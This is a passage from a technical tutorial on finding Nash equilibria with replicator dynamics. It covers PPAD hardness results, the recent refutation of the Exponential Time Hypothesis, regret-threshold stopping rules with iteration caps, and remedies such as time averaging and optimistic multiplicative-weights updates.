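Suppose a program could compute one step of the straight-line rule in polynomial time without being given the equilibrium. That step gives a direction, and the equilibrium lies somewhere on the line in that direction. In a two-player game, the payoff of each pure strategy is linear along the line and each player's average payoff is quadratic, so the equilibrium conditions are quadratic inequalities in one variable, which are easy to solve. The program could then find an equilibrium in polynomial time from a single step, so P would equal PPAD.

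Biggar and colleagues also construct a more elaborate convergent rule, which divides the space into regions, each with a different equilibrium. One step from a random profile would show whether the game has more than one equilibrium. Deciding this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If a version of this rule could be computed quickly, NP would equal RP, so fast randomised algorithms could solve all those problems.

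### Cheap steps that always make progress

These two results leave open whether there is another convergent rule in which each step takes little computation. Such a rule might still need exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium, so it would not necessarily give a fast algorithm.

Biggar and colleagues prove that PPAD = CLS if a program for some update rule meets three conditions in every game. The program must compute both the next profile and a Lyapunov function, which measures progress, in polynomial time. It must also store profiles with limited precision and reach an equilibrium in finitely many steps on every run.

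PLS is the class of local search problems, in which the task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour, and one can quickly check whether a given candidate has one. If an update rule and its Lyapunov function can both be computed quickly, equilibrium search becomes such a problem. The candidates are profiles, each profile's neighbour is the one the rule produces next, and the Lyapunov function determines which is better. Every problem in PPAD would then also be in PLS. CLS consists of exactly the problems in both classes, so it would equal PPAD, but researchers widely believe that it is smaller.

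In potential games, the potential is already a measure of this kind that is quick to compute. Total regret is quick to compute in any two-player game. But by this theorem, unless PPAD = CLS, no rule whose steps are quick to compute can work in every game by lowering total regret at each step until it reaches zero.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if an update rule converged to equilibrium in every game and its steps could be computed efficiently, then P = PPAD, even if the rule had no efficiently computable Lyapunov function. The conjecture is open, but they consider it very plausible, mainly because decades of research have produced no such rule. They also give a reason to expect that a proof will be difficult.

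The usual kind of proof would treat the rule as a black box, query it for the next step at polynomially many profiles, and compute an equilibrium from the answers. Biggar and colleagues show that an adversary can defeat this strategy if P ≠ PPAD. The adversary answers each query with a tiny step in a direction that the questioner could have computed without the query. After the last query, the adversary can always construct a convergent rule that agrees with every answer and moves straight towards an equilibrium almost everywhere else. The answers therefore did not help the questioner find that equilibrium.

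### What a polynomial cap rules out

Whether or not the conjecture holds, no rule whose steps take little computation can find equilibria quickly in every game unless P = PPAD. The same is true of finding a good approximation. According to *Pure-Circuit* (2022), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved PPAD-completeness for approximations with an exponentially small ε. Chen, Deng and Teng then extended this result to a polynomially small ε, one that shrinks like 1 divided by a fixed power of the game's size.

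A search that stops at a regret threshold λ or after M iterations runs in polynomial time if each step takes polynomial time and M is a polynomial in the size of the game. If every run also met a threshold of the size that Chen, Deng and Teng consider, the search would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time. So unless P = PPAD, in some games the search reaches its iteration cap before it meets the threshold.

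Unlike the theorems about continuous rules, this argument covers rules that use memory and every player's payoffs, and it applies under any definition of convergence. It also holds if the rule is restarted a polynomial number of times, though with random starts the conclusion would be a fast randomised algorithm for PPAD. However, the result concerns how running time grows with size in the hardest games, so it does not imply that a particular ten-strategy game is hard, and it gives no numerical value for M.

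### Accepting a constant amount of regret

Many users would accept a fixed ε, such as 1% of the payoff range, however large the game is. With ε fixed, an algorithm for two-player games can find an ε-equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) for n strategies per player. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* credits the algorithm to Lipton, Markakis and Mehta.

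It depends on a sampling argument. Suppose payoffs are between 0 and 1. Starting from any equilibrium, we draw k pure strategies at random from each player's mixture and replace the mixture with the frequencies in the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this changes a given pure strategy's expected payoff by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The two players have 2n pure strategies in total, so if k is greater than 2 ln(4n)/ε², there is a positive probability that none of their payoffs changes by more than ε/2.

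In that case, the new profile is an ε-equilibrium. The sampled strategies were best replies before the change because they all came from the support of an equilibrium strategy. Their payoffs have each fallen by at most ε/2, and no alternative's payoff has risen by more than ε/2, so a player can gain at most ε by switching. So there is an ε-equilibrium in which every probability is a multiple of 1/k, and a program can find one by trying all such profiles. There are at most n^(2k) of them, and k grows only in proportion to log n.

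The algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, k is about 1,200, and the algorithm has more than 10¹⁵⁰ mixtures to try for each player.

In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein proved that if End-of-the-Line takes almost exponential time, then for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-equilibrium of an n × n game takes time n^((log n)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) goes to zero as n grows. This nearly matches the running time of the sampling algorithm, so a much faster algorithm is unlikely. *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* describes the assumption as "a strong, new conjecture". If it holds, a search limited to polynomially many steps, each computable in polynomial time, must sometimes fail even with a constant threshold. But the theorem only asserts that some such constant exists, so it does not establish that a threshold like 0.1 is too strict.

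### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Rubinstein's assumption is called "ETH for PPAD", after the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-variable clauses.

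The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that runs in about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) time, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since given an elementary 18-page proof, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

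ETH for PPAD is a separate assumption that End-of-the-Line takes time 2^(Ω̃(n)) to solve. *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) specifies that n is the size of the two circuits. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of any fixed power of log n.

The new algorithm affects this assumption because it can be used to solve End-of-the-Line in time at most 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)). Checking whether a node is the end of a path takes only a few evaluations of the circuits. This check can be written as a 3-SAT formula with one variable per gate, and the number of variables is proportional to n. A program can then find a solution by fixing the bits of the node one at a time, using the new algorithm to test each choice.

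This would refute an assumption of the plain form 2^(cn), but not Rubinstein's, because the new exponent is smaller than n by a factor of less than √log n, and the tilde allows for that. A further improvement could still refute Rubinstein's assumption, ETH for PPAD. For example, an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute it by the same translation. Even then, the lower bound might be true. Fortnow makes the same point about the many results that relied on the original hypothesis.

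The new algorithm also has no effect on searches that can be run in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory. Even in theory, the algorithm doesn't affect the hardness results for polynomially small ε, because they rely on P ≠ PPAD and not on any version of ETH.

One related lower bound did use the original hypothesis. It concerns the harder task of finding an approximate equilibrium that also gives the players a high combined payoff. That hypothesis is now known to be false, but the proof still shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for this task would make it possible to solve SAT in time of about 2^(√n), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. That would be far faster than the algorithms known in October 2026.

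## Stopping on a regret threshold with an iteration cap

A replicator run may never converge, so a program needs a rule for ending it. Wang and Wellman end a run as soon as total regret falls to a threshold λ. If that has not happened after M updates, they return the profile with the lowest total regret so far.

### The procedure

The user supplies a game, a step size α, a threshold λ above zero and a cap M. The program then works as follows.

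1. Start from a profile in which every pure strategy has positive probability, such as the uniform one.
2. Compute the payoff of each pure strategy against the current profile. Use these payoffs to calculate total regret.
3. If this total is the lowest so far, save the profile and its total regret.
4. If the total is at most λ, stop and return the current profile.
5. If the program has already made M updates, stop and return the saved profile.
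6. Otherwise, update all players' strategies simultaneously, using the payoffs from step 2, and go back to step 2.

Wang and Wellman describe the cap and the lowest-regret rule in their text, but their printed listing omits both. The listing repeats the update while total regret exceeds λ and then returns the current profile. A program copied from it would never finish if regret stayed above λ.

The program tests regret before each update, so it returns the starting profile unchanged if that profile already meets the threshold. It tests the cap after the regret, so it also checks the profile that the last update produces, and a run with M updates includes M + 1 regret calculations. These calculations take almost no computation here. *When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies games that unfold as a tree of moves, where an exact regret check takes about as much computation as one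 iteration of the solver.

Saving the best profile matters because the last one can be much worse. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) therefore measures the last profile, the best profile and the time average separately. In Li and Huang's experiments with regret matching, another family of iterative methods, one solver's regret routinely reached its lowest point and then rose by a factor of ten.

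Li and Huang also criticise a benchmark that reported the lowest regret found at about 19 checkpoints, spread over some 262,000 iterations, without disclosing this selection. A user who took the solver's final output would have got higher regret. In Wang and Wellman's procedure the selection is part of the method, and a program that checks regret at every step can't miss a brief dip. The program should still report the regret of the returned profile and whether the run met λ or reached the cap.

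### What a met threshold certifies

A profile whose total regret is at most λ is a λ-equilibrium, because no player's regret can exceed the total. This argument uses only the payoffs and the profile, so it holds even if the run was cycling, the steps were too large or the profile was a guess. It also holds if rounding has reduced a strategy's probability to zero, since the regret calculation still includes that strategy. The theorem that limits of interior runs are equilibria is harder to use because it requires the run to converge, which no finite stretch of the run can confirm.

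Anyone with the payoffs can repeat the check, often without the whole table. Wellman and colleagues note that it requires only the payoffs of the profile itself and of the profiles that one player could reach by deviating alone. In a game with three players and three strategies each, checking a pure profile requires 7 of the 27 cells, and checking a profile in which every player mixes over two strategies requires 20.

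The certificate covers only the game supplied to the program, which may have estimated payoffs or lack some strategies. It is also subject to rounding error. Li and Huang did not allow for this, and they note that their certified results therefore mean only that the computed bound is below the threshold. With payoffs near 1 and λ = 0.01, errors of around 10⁻¹⁵ are harmless.

A run may never meet the threshold, even though every finite game has an equilibrium and so has profiles with total regret below any positive λ. A failed run is therefore no evidence about whether the game has a good approximate equilibrium. The threshold must be positive because even a convergent run usually approaches its limit without reaching it. For example, an interior run that converges to a pure equilibrium has positive regret at every finite time in exact arithmetic.

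### Matching pennies with two thresholds

Take the matching pennies run from (0.7, 0.5), which starts with a total regret of 0.4, all of it the column player's.

With λ = 0.5, the program stops before its first update and returns the starting profile. This result is correct, since neither player can gain more than 0.5 by deviating, but payoffs in this game run from −1 to 1, so the threshold allows a gain of a quarter of the payoff range.

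With λ = 0.3, the run goes to the cap. Under simultaneous linear updates with α = 0.1, the first update moves it to (0.7, 0.48) and raises total regret to 0.44. Regret later falls and rises again as the run circles, but it never gets back to 0.4. To see why, write a = |2x − 1| and b = |2y − 1|, so that total regret is a + b. Then

(a + b)² ≥ a² + b² − a²b² = 1 − 16x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

Simultaneous linear updates drift outward, which reduces the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) and makes the right side grow at every step. The right side starts at 0.16, the square of 0.4, so every later profile has a total regret above 0.4. The program returns its starting profile, whatever the value of M.

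A run can also meet a threshold without getting closer to equilibrium. Starting from (0.65, 0.65), where total regret is 0.6, a run with λ = 0.5 stops after seven updates at about (0.712, 0.527), where total regret is 0.48. This profile is slightly farther from (1/2, 1/2) than the start was. Regret has fallen because the column player now mixes almost evenly, which leaves the row player with little to gain. With λ = 0.3, the run from this start also reaches the cap, and the program returns the profile from the eighth update, where total regret is 0.44.

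### Movement, step counts and regret

According to Wellman and colleagues, programs typically stop when the probabilities barely change or after a maximum number of steps, and then calculate the regret of the result. For example, gameanalysis, a Python library for empirical games, ends a run when the length of the latest change in the mixture is at most 10⁻⁸, or after 10,000 steps. It then discards the result if its regret is 0.001 or more.

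Small movement is a poor sign of equilibrium. For example, in single-population rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and −2 for a loss, the shares barely change when nearly everyone plays rock and paper and scissors each have a share of 10⁻⁸. A linear step with α = 0.1 raises paper's share by 10⁻⁹ and lowers scissors' share by 2 × 10⁻⁹. The total change has length about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, so a run that stops when the change falls below 10⁻⁸ would end here. Yet a player who switched from rock to paper would gain almost exactly 1, and if the run had continued, paper would have taken over within about 200 steps.

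Runs in this game reach such profiles. If the next strategy to take over has a share of 10⁻³ when a continuous-time run arrives at one corner, that share is about 10⁻⁶ at the next corner and 10⁻¹² at the one after. At the last of these corners, the departing strategy's share shrinks as e^(−2t) while the next strategy's share grows as e^t, and the two shares are equal at about 10⁻⁸.

The error arises because a linear step changes each probability by α times its current size times the strategy's advantage over the average, whereas regret is the largest advantage. From an interior profile, a player's regret therefore equals the largest *proportional* increase in any of that player's probabilities, divided by α. A movement rule measures absolute changes, so a rare strategy with a large advantage barely affects the measurement. The rule also becomes laxer as α shrinks, since smaller steps mean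 smaller changes. Dividing the movement by α corrects for step size, but rare strategies still have too little effect.

A rule that stops a run when the probabilities stop changing can also keep it going after the regret is low enough. In matching pennies from (0.51, 0.5), the exact solution circles forever with a total regret of at most 0.028. With a regret threshold of 0.03, the run stops at the starting profile, but under the movement rule it continues to the iteration cap.

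Checking regret after a run ends, as gameanalysis does, catches the false stop in rock-paper-scissors. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman also filter their results by regret. But gameanalysis keeps only the last mixture of each run, so it loses any mixture with lower regret from earlier in the run. According to its documentation, a user can ask for the lowest-regret result when none qualifies, but this option compares only the final results of different runs.

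A fixed number of steps makes the running time predictable, and it works well when theory ensures convergence and tests show how long it takes. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) uses a fixed count for games in which all players share the same payoff. With a step size of 1, the average update in 10,000 random games became negligible within 100 steps, and the paper used 10,000 steps in all its experiments to be safe. If the dynamics cycle, however, a fixed count returns whatever profile the run has reached when it stops. Wang and Wellman found that the number of updates required varied considerably even among games that met the threshold.

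One could also stop on a prediction of regret. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) tests such a rule for zero-sum games, and the rule saved 98–99% of the iterations. The true regret was close to or below the target in about nine-tenths of the stopped runs, but about 500 times the target in the worst case. There is little reason to accept that risk with replicator dynamics, because calculating the exact regret takes almost no extra computation.

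### Choosing the threshold

Regret is in the same units as payoffs, so interpreting a threshold requires knowing the payoff scale. The default of 0.001 in gameanalysis is 0.1% of the payoff range if payoffs run from 0 to 1. In Wellman and colleagues' three-player auction example, where payoffs run from 22.0 to 51.5, it would be about 0.003%. Wang and Wellman note that a threshold can be reused in another game only if the two games have comparable payoff scales.

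Rescaling payoffs makes regrets comparable across games. *The Right Solver at the Right Time* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each player's mean payoff, then divides both players' payoffs by the largest remaining absolute value. The subtraction leaves regret unchanged. The rescaled payoffs can span a range of 2, from −1 to 1, so a threshold of 0.02 on this scale can correspond to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

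Sun and colleagues divide both players' payoffs by the same number, which preserves the relative weight of their regrets in the total. If one player's payoffs are in dollars and the other's are in points, adding their regrets is meaningless unless each player's payoffs are first rescaled separately. Separate rescaling leaves the equilibria unchanged, but it alters how fast each player's strategy changes relative to the other's, which may change where the run ends.

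The threshold can limit either the players' total regret or each player's regret. With many players, a limit of ε on the total is much stricter than an ε-equilibrium requires. If twenty players have equal regrets, for example, each regret must be at most ε/20. Stopping when the largest individual regret falls to ε avoids this.

A sensible ε depends on which payoff differences matter. If changing a trading strategy costs a firm $50, no firm has a reason to change in a profile where it could gain at most $50 by doing so. Payoffs estimated by simulation also have sampling error. The standard error of an average over 10,000 independent simulations is 1% of the standard deviation of a single result. If ε is far below this error, the program runs extra iterations to solve a game whose payoffs are not known that precisely.

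The regret of the starting profile is also worth computing first. In Bach or Stravinsky, the uniform profile has a total regret of 0.5, so if λ is 0.5 or more, the method returns that profile without searching. Wang and Wellman sometimes want a loose threshold because they use the result to train new strategies, but someone who wants an equilibrium should set λ well below the starting regret.

When it is unclear which regret threshold to use, a single run can test several. The program uses the smallest one to decide when to stop, and records the iteration at which total regret first falls to each threshold, say 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The user can then see how many more iterations each smaller threshold takes.

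### Choosing the cap

A run capped at M steps of size α covers at most Mα units of time, so the same M can allow very different amounts of time in different programs. Wang and Wellman use α = 0.001, so 10,000 steps cover ten units. The update in gameanalysis has an implicit step size of about 1 or more when payoffs range from 0 to 1, so its default cap of 10,000 steps covers roughly 10,000 units or more.

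The time a run needs depends on the payoff gaps between strategies. In the simplest case, a player starts with equal probabilities on two strategies, one of which always earns δ more than the other. After time t, the worse strategy has probability 1/(1 + e^(δt)), and the player's regret is δ times this. Regret therefore falls to ε at time

t = (1/δ) log(δ/ε − 1)

provided that δ is more than 2ε. If it is less, the starting profile already meets the limit. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the exponential update gives the following results.

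| Payoff gap δ | Time needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 22.0 | 220 |
| 0.05 | 27.7 | 278 |
| 0.03 | 23.1 | 232 |
| 0.02 or less | 0 | 0 |

Regret falls to ε quickly when the payoff gap is large, and it starts below ε when the gap is very small. It takes longest when the gap is about 4.6ε, at about 0.28/ε units of time. With step size α, the iteration cap M should therefore be at least 0.28/(αε), which is about 280 steps here and would be about 2,800 if ε were ten times smaller.

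Most games need more steps, because a strategy that did badly early in the run may be rare by the time it becomes the best reply and then need time to recover. For a strategy with probability 0.001 and an advantage of 0.05, the bound of 138 time units corresponds to about 1,400 steps with α = 0.1.

The gap can also shrink as the run proceeds. Nashpy's *Use replicator dynamics* has a single-population example in which the first strategy earns 3 against itself and 2 against the second, while the second earns 4 and 2. If q is the share of the first strategy, the gap is also q, so the equation is

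dq/dt = −q²(1 − q)

The default run covers ten units of time and ends with a share q of about 10% of the population still using the worse strategy. One player's regret is then q², or about 0.01, which may already be small enough. But q now falls only in proportion to 1/t, so reducing that regret to 10⁻⁴ takes about 103 units of time, and reducing it to 10⁻⁶ takes about 1,005. If the payoff gap between the strategies were constant, regret would fall exponentially.

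These calculations give a rough minimum, and a trial on similar games gives a better estimate. Sun and colleagues record the computation needed to first reach a target regret and the share of games that reach it within the budget. They include the games that miss the target in their results. Otherwise, the average time would describe only the easy games, and a short cap would look better than it is. A user can run a sample of games with a generous cap, plot the share that has met λ by each step, and set M where the curve levels off.

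Limited computing time may require a lower cap. At a tenth of a second per step, 10,000 steps take about 17 minutes, and a hundred starts take more than a day. When comparing methods, Sun and colleagues count payoff evaluations instead of iterations, because one of their methods uses two evaluations per update and the others use one.

### Reading a regret log

A log of total regret at every step helps to explain why a run reached its cap. The log should also include the lowest total so far and the smallest probability in the profile. Besides these three numbers per step, the program needs to store only two full profiles, the best and the latest. It needs the latest to continue the run, since restarting from the best could repeat the same loop.

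In a slowly converging run, the lowest total regret keeps falling. If regret falls by a constant factor per step, one can estimate how many steps remain. Near the end of the stag hunt run, for example, one player's regret falls by about a fifth per step, so it should fall from 0.011 at step 35 to 10⁻⁶ in about 42 more steps. In the Nashpy example, regret falls by a factor of about 100 for every tenfold increase in time, which is a straight line on log-log axes. A longer run will meet the threshold in both cases.

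Falling regret does not necessarily mean the profile is settling. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* notes that in zero-sum games, if regret goes to zero, the run approaches the set of equilibria, but this alone does not show that it approaches a single equilibrium.

In a cycling run, total regret keeps rising and falling between similar limits, and its lowest value stops improving after the first loop. If the run drifts outward, each low point is higher than the one before. The table gives the approximate total regret in matching pennies for a run from (0.7, 0.5), at the start and after each loop.

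| Simultaneous linear update | Start | One loop | Two loops | Three loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| α = 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Exact solution | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Repeating a run with a smaller α shows whether the drift comes from the steps or from the game. In matching pennies, dividing α by ten reduces the growth over the first loop from about 33% to 3%, so the drift comes from the steps. The strategies still cycle, though, and neither a smaller α nor a larger M will bring regret below 0.4. In rock-paper-scissors with a loss of 2 and a win of 1, small deviations from equal thirds grow by about 18% per unit of time however short the steps are, so the drift comes from the game.

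Once that run nears the boundary, its log shows plateaus where one player's regret is close to 1. Each plateau lasts about twice as long as the one before, with brief dips between them. Meanwhile, the smallest probability falls toward the smallest positive number the computer can represent.

A single rise in regret isn't enough to diagnose any of these problems. In the stag hunt, regret rises for the first ten steps of a run that converges. In hawk-dove with two populations that start almost alike, regret falls as the run approaches the mixed equilibrium, rises as one player becomes more hawkish, and falls again near a pure equilibrium. Identifying a cycle requires a log that covers several rises and falls. For matching pennies with α = 0.1, where regret rises and falls once about every 16 steps, a hundred steps are enough. With α = 0.001, covering the same stretch takes 10,000 steps.

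## What to do when the cap is reached

If a run reaches its cap while its lowest regret is still falling, the easiest remedy is to let it continue. Once the lowest regret has stopped falling, the user has to change the settings, the profile that the program returns, the update rule or the solver.

### Smaller steps and new starting points

Dividing α by ten helps when the step size prevents convergence, as in the congestion game where two drivers kept swapping roads, but not when the exact solution cycles, as in matching pennies.

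The next thing to try is a different starting point. Wellman and colleagues describe running from several starting points as common practice, both to deal with non-convergence and to find more than one equilibrium. In their experience, replicator dynamics usually work on the empirical games people study, but they recommend having a backup algorithm because success is not guaranteed.

The value of restarting depends on the share q of starting points that lead to an equilibrium. The probability that k independent random starts all fail is (1 − q)ᵏ. For a hundred starts, this is 0.6% if q is 5% and 37% if q is 1%. In matching pennies, the exact dynamics meet a total-regret threshold of 0.05 only on the small loops around the centre, which cover about 0.2% of all profiles. A hundred random starts then have about an 18% chance of at least one success, and any run that succeeds does so only because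 it started close to the equilibrium.

With one population per player, only strict equilibria attract every nearby run, and a program can find those by scanning the payoff table. So restarts are most useful when the table is too large to scan, or in a single-population search, where mixed equilibria can also attract runs. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman run many restarts in parallel on a graphics card. This saves the most time in small games, because a single run of a large game can occupy the whole card.

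The starting points should cover the space of mixed strategies evenly. To sample it uniformly, a program can draw an independent exponential random number for each pure strategy and divide each number by their sum. Doing the same with uniform random numbers produces too many mixtures near the centre.

### Returning the time average

In two-player zero-sum games, a cycling run still contains the answer, because the average of the profiles it visits approaches equilibrium. The proof uses cumulative regret, which is what a player would have gained over the whole run by playing the best single strategy throughout:

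Rᵢ(T) = maxₛ ∫₀ᵀ [uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)] dt

Under the replicator equation, the expression in brackets is the rate of change of log σᵢ(s). Write p₀(s) and p_T(s) for player i's probability of s at the start and at time T. Then

∫₀ᵀ [uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)] dt = log p_T(s) − log p₀(s) ≤ log(1/p₀(s))

because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Sorin credits this short proof to a 2009 paper he wrote with Josef Hofbauer and Yannick Viossat. From a uniform start over k strategies, a player's cumulative regret never exceeds log k, however long the run lasts and whatever the other players do.

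Now average each player's strategy over the run. In a two-player game, a pure strategy's payoff is linear in the opponent's strategy, so its average payoff during the run equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. In a zero-sum game, the players' actual payoffs also cancel when we add their regrets, both during the run and at the average profile. This leaves

total regret of the averages = [R₁(T) + R₂(T)] / T

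The numerator is bounded, so the total regret of the averages is at most a constant divided by T. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for networks of two-player games in which all the players' payoffs sum to zero.

In matching pennies started from (0.7, 0.5), the smallest starting probabilities are 0.3 for the row player and 0.5 for the column player. The bound is therefore [log(1/0.3) + log(1/0.5)]/T, or about 1.90/T, which guarantees a total regret of at most 0.05 by time 38. The averages reach this level much sooner. After one full loop, at about time 6.6, every probability is back at its starting value, so both cumulative regrets are zero and the averages are exactly (1/2, 1/2). A program that checks the regret of the averages at every step will therefore stop within the first loop.

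This check takes little extra computation in a two-player game. The program already computes each pure strategy's payoff at every step, and the running average of those payoffs is the payoff against the opponent's average strategy. With more players, payoffs are generally not linear in the others' joint strategies, so the program must compute them separately at the average profile.

Fixed steps add an error that does not go away. Suppose a player uses the exponential update for n steps of size α, and the payoffs of that player's strategies never differ by more than w. If the best single strategy in hindsight started with probability p, the player's cumulative regret per step is at most

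log(1/p)/(αn) + αw²/8

The first term is the continuous-time bound, since αn is the time covered, and the second depends only on the step size α. In matching pennies w is 2, so the two players' second terms add up to α, and with α = 0.1 the bound never falls below 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes the fewest steps, about 3,040, when α = 0.025. These are worst-case figures. The real error is smaller near the centre, where the payoffs of heads and tails differ by much less than 2. The bound also holds while the run spirals outward, so averaging still works despite the drift.

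Discarding the early part of the run can loosen the bound, because it then uses the probabilities at the time averaging begins, and some of these may be tiny. A strategy with probability 10⁻⁹ contributes 20.7 to the numerator instead of 0.7.

Averaging is also a poor choice for a run that converges. The average approaches the same limit, but the weight on early profiles shrinks only as 1/T, while the latest profile often approaches the limit exponentially fast. A program can track both and return whichever has the lower regret.

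### Why averaging can fail in other games

The bound on cumulative regret holds in every game, but outside zero-sum games it doesn't guarantee that the players' average strategies form a Nash equilibrium. It does ensure that average joint play (the probability of each pure profile, averaged over the run) approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, as Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games*. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over pure profiles from which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to a single strategy.

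Such a distribution can correlate the players' choices. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose a fair coin sends both players to Bach or both to Stravinsky. Each player's expected payoff is 2.5, and a player who committed to their own favourite would expect only 1.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player goes to each concert half the time. If they randomised independently with those probabilities, they would go to different concerts half the time, each would expect 1.25, and total regret would be 0.5.

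The same failure occurs in a run on Shapley's game. The players cycle through six profiles and almost never reach the three where both get −1, but independent draws from their average strategies land on one of those three about 13% to 16% of the time. The players' payoffs sum to −2 there and to 1 everywhere else, so each such draw lowers their combined payoff by 3. Because cumulative regret is bounded, the best replies to the averages earn a combined payoff close to 1 in the long run. The total regret of the averages is therefore about three times the probability of such a draw, and it keeps moving between about 0.39 and 0.49. A longer run does not help, because each stay at a profile is 2.5 times as long as the last and pulls the averages toward that profile.

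Averages do approach equilibria in some two-player games that are not zero-sum. Sorin closely links the averages of a replicator run to best-reply dynamics, in which each player moves steadily toward a best reply to the other's current strategy. In the long run the averages stay within the global attractor of best-reply dynamics, so they approach the set of equilibria if that attractor consists only of equilibria. Few users will know in advance whether their game meets this condition, but they can easily check the regret of the averages afterwards.

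One can instead return the joint distribution, but it is a much weaker result. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct learning rules with low cumulative regret that converge to coarse correlated equilibria made up entirely of strictly dominated strategies. Replicator runs avoid this problem because strictly dominated strategies die out, but a user who needs independent strategies for the players still does not have them.

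### Optimistic updates

A small change to the exponential update makes the run itself converge in zero-sum games. Let uₜ(s) be the payoff of strategy s against the profile at step t. The optimistic update is

σₜ₊₁(s) ∝ σₜ(s) exp(α[2uₜ(s) − uₜ₋₁(s)])

It uses uₜ + (uₜ − uₜ₋₁) as a forecast of the next payoff, which assumes that the latest change will repeat. Each player thus reacts to where the opponent's strategy is heading. The program needs to store only one extra set of payoffs.

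Near the centre in matching pennies, the plain update increases the distance from equilibrium at every step, while the optimistic update multiplies it by √([1 + √(1 − 4α²)]/2) for step sizes α up to 1/2. With α = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 0.5% per step. Reducing it to an eighth, roughly what it takes to lower total regret from 0.4 to 0.05, needs about 410 steps. With α = 0.3, the distance shrinks by 5% per step and the same reduction takes about 40 steps. Very small steps are a mistake here because the shrinkage per step is roughly proportional to α².

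Earlier proofs of convergence in zero-sum games assumed a unique equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) removes that assumption. It proves that the run converges to an equilibrium from any interior start if the step size is constant and below a limit set by how fast payoffs change with the profile. The theorem covers a wider class of problems than zero-sum games, but it gives no convergence rate.

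In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) study harmonic games, which can have more than two players and need not be zero-sum. A game is harmonic if some positive weighting of the players' strategies makes the weighted gains from all single-player switches sum to zero at every pure profile. In matching pennies, one player always gains 2 by switching and the other always loses 2, so the gains sum to zero with equal weights. Every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium is harmonic. Under a mild condition on the game, the optimistic update converges to an equilibrium, and the bound on its divergence from that equilibrium falls by a constant factor per step. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also prove that the plain update moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate when each player's payoff is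 a sum of two-player interactions.

That constant factor can be very close to one. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* tests the method on two zero-sum games with two strategies per player, using 1,500 steps and a step size of 0.2 for each. Convergence is much slower when the equilibrium probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 than when they are equal. In general, if δ is the smallest probability in a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, the guaranteed time to converge grows exponentially in 1/δ, and the paper proves that this dependence is unavoidable. The run spends long stretches near the boundary, where the correction has almost no effect.

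Saving the lowest-regret profile helps in these cases. For any number of steps, the latest profile still has substantial regret in some two-strategy game. But the same paper proves that in all zero-sum games of that size, the lowest total regret so far falls roughly as 1/√T, where T is now the number of steps.

Averaging an optimistic run is safer still, because in zero-sum games its averages have a total regret proportional to 1/T even with a fixed step size, so the α-sized error disappears. The extra error in the optimistic regret bound depends on how much payoffs change from one step to the next, not on their size. Cai and colleagues use this to build a rule whose actual profiles converge at the 1/T rate. Their rule is useful when players have to use their strategies as they learn, but a program that only has to return a good profile at the end can return the average.

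The optimistic update does not make a run converge in every game. It corrects the error introduced by taking discrete steps, so it cannot reverse growth already present in the differential equation. Near the equilibrium of Shapley's game, deviations grow as e^(t/2), and they still grow under the optimistic update when α is small. Unless P = PPAD, no update rule that runs in polynomial time per step can find an equilibrium in polynomially many steps in every game.

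### Entropy and mutation terms

Another approach changes the differential equation so that cycles spiral inward. One version rewards each player for mixing, by adding τ times the entropy of their strategy to their payoff. Entropy is −Σ σᵢ(s) log σᵢ(s), which is zero for a pure strategy and log k for the uniform mixture of k strategies. The log-ratio of two strategies then changes at the rate

[uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(r, σ₋ᵢ)] − τ log [σᵢ(s)/σᵢ(r)]

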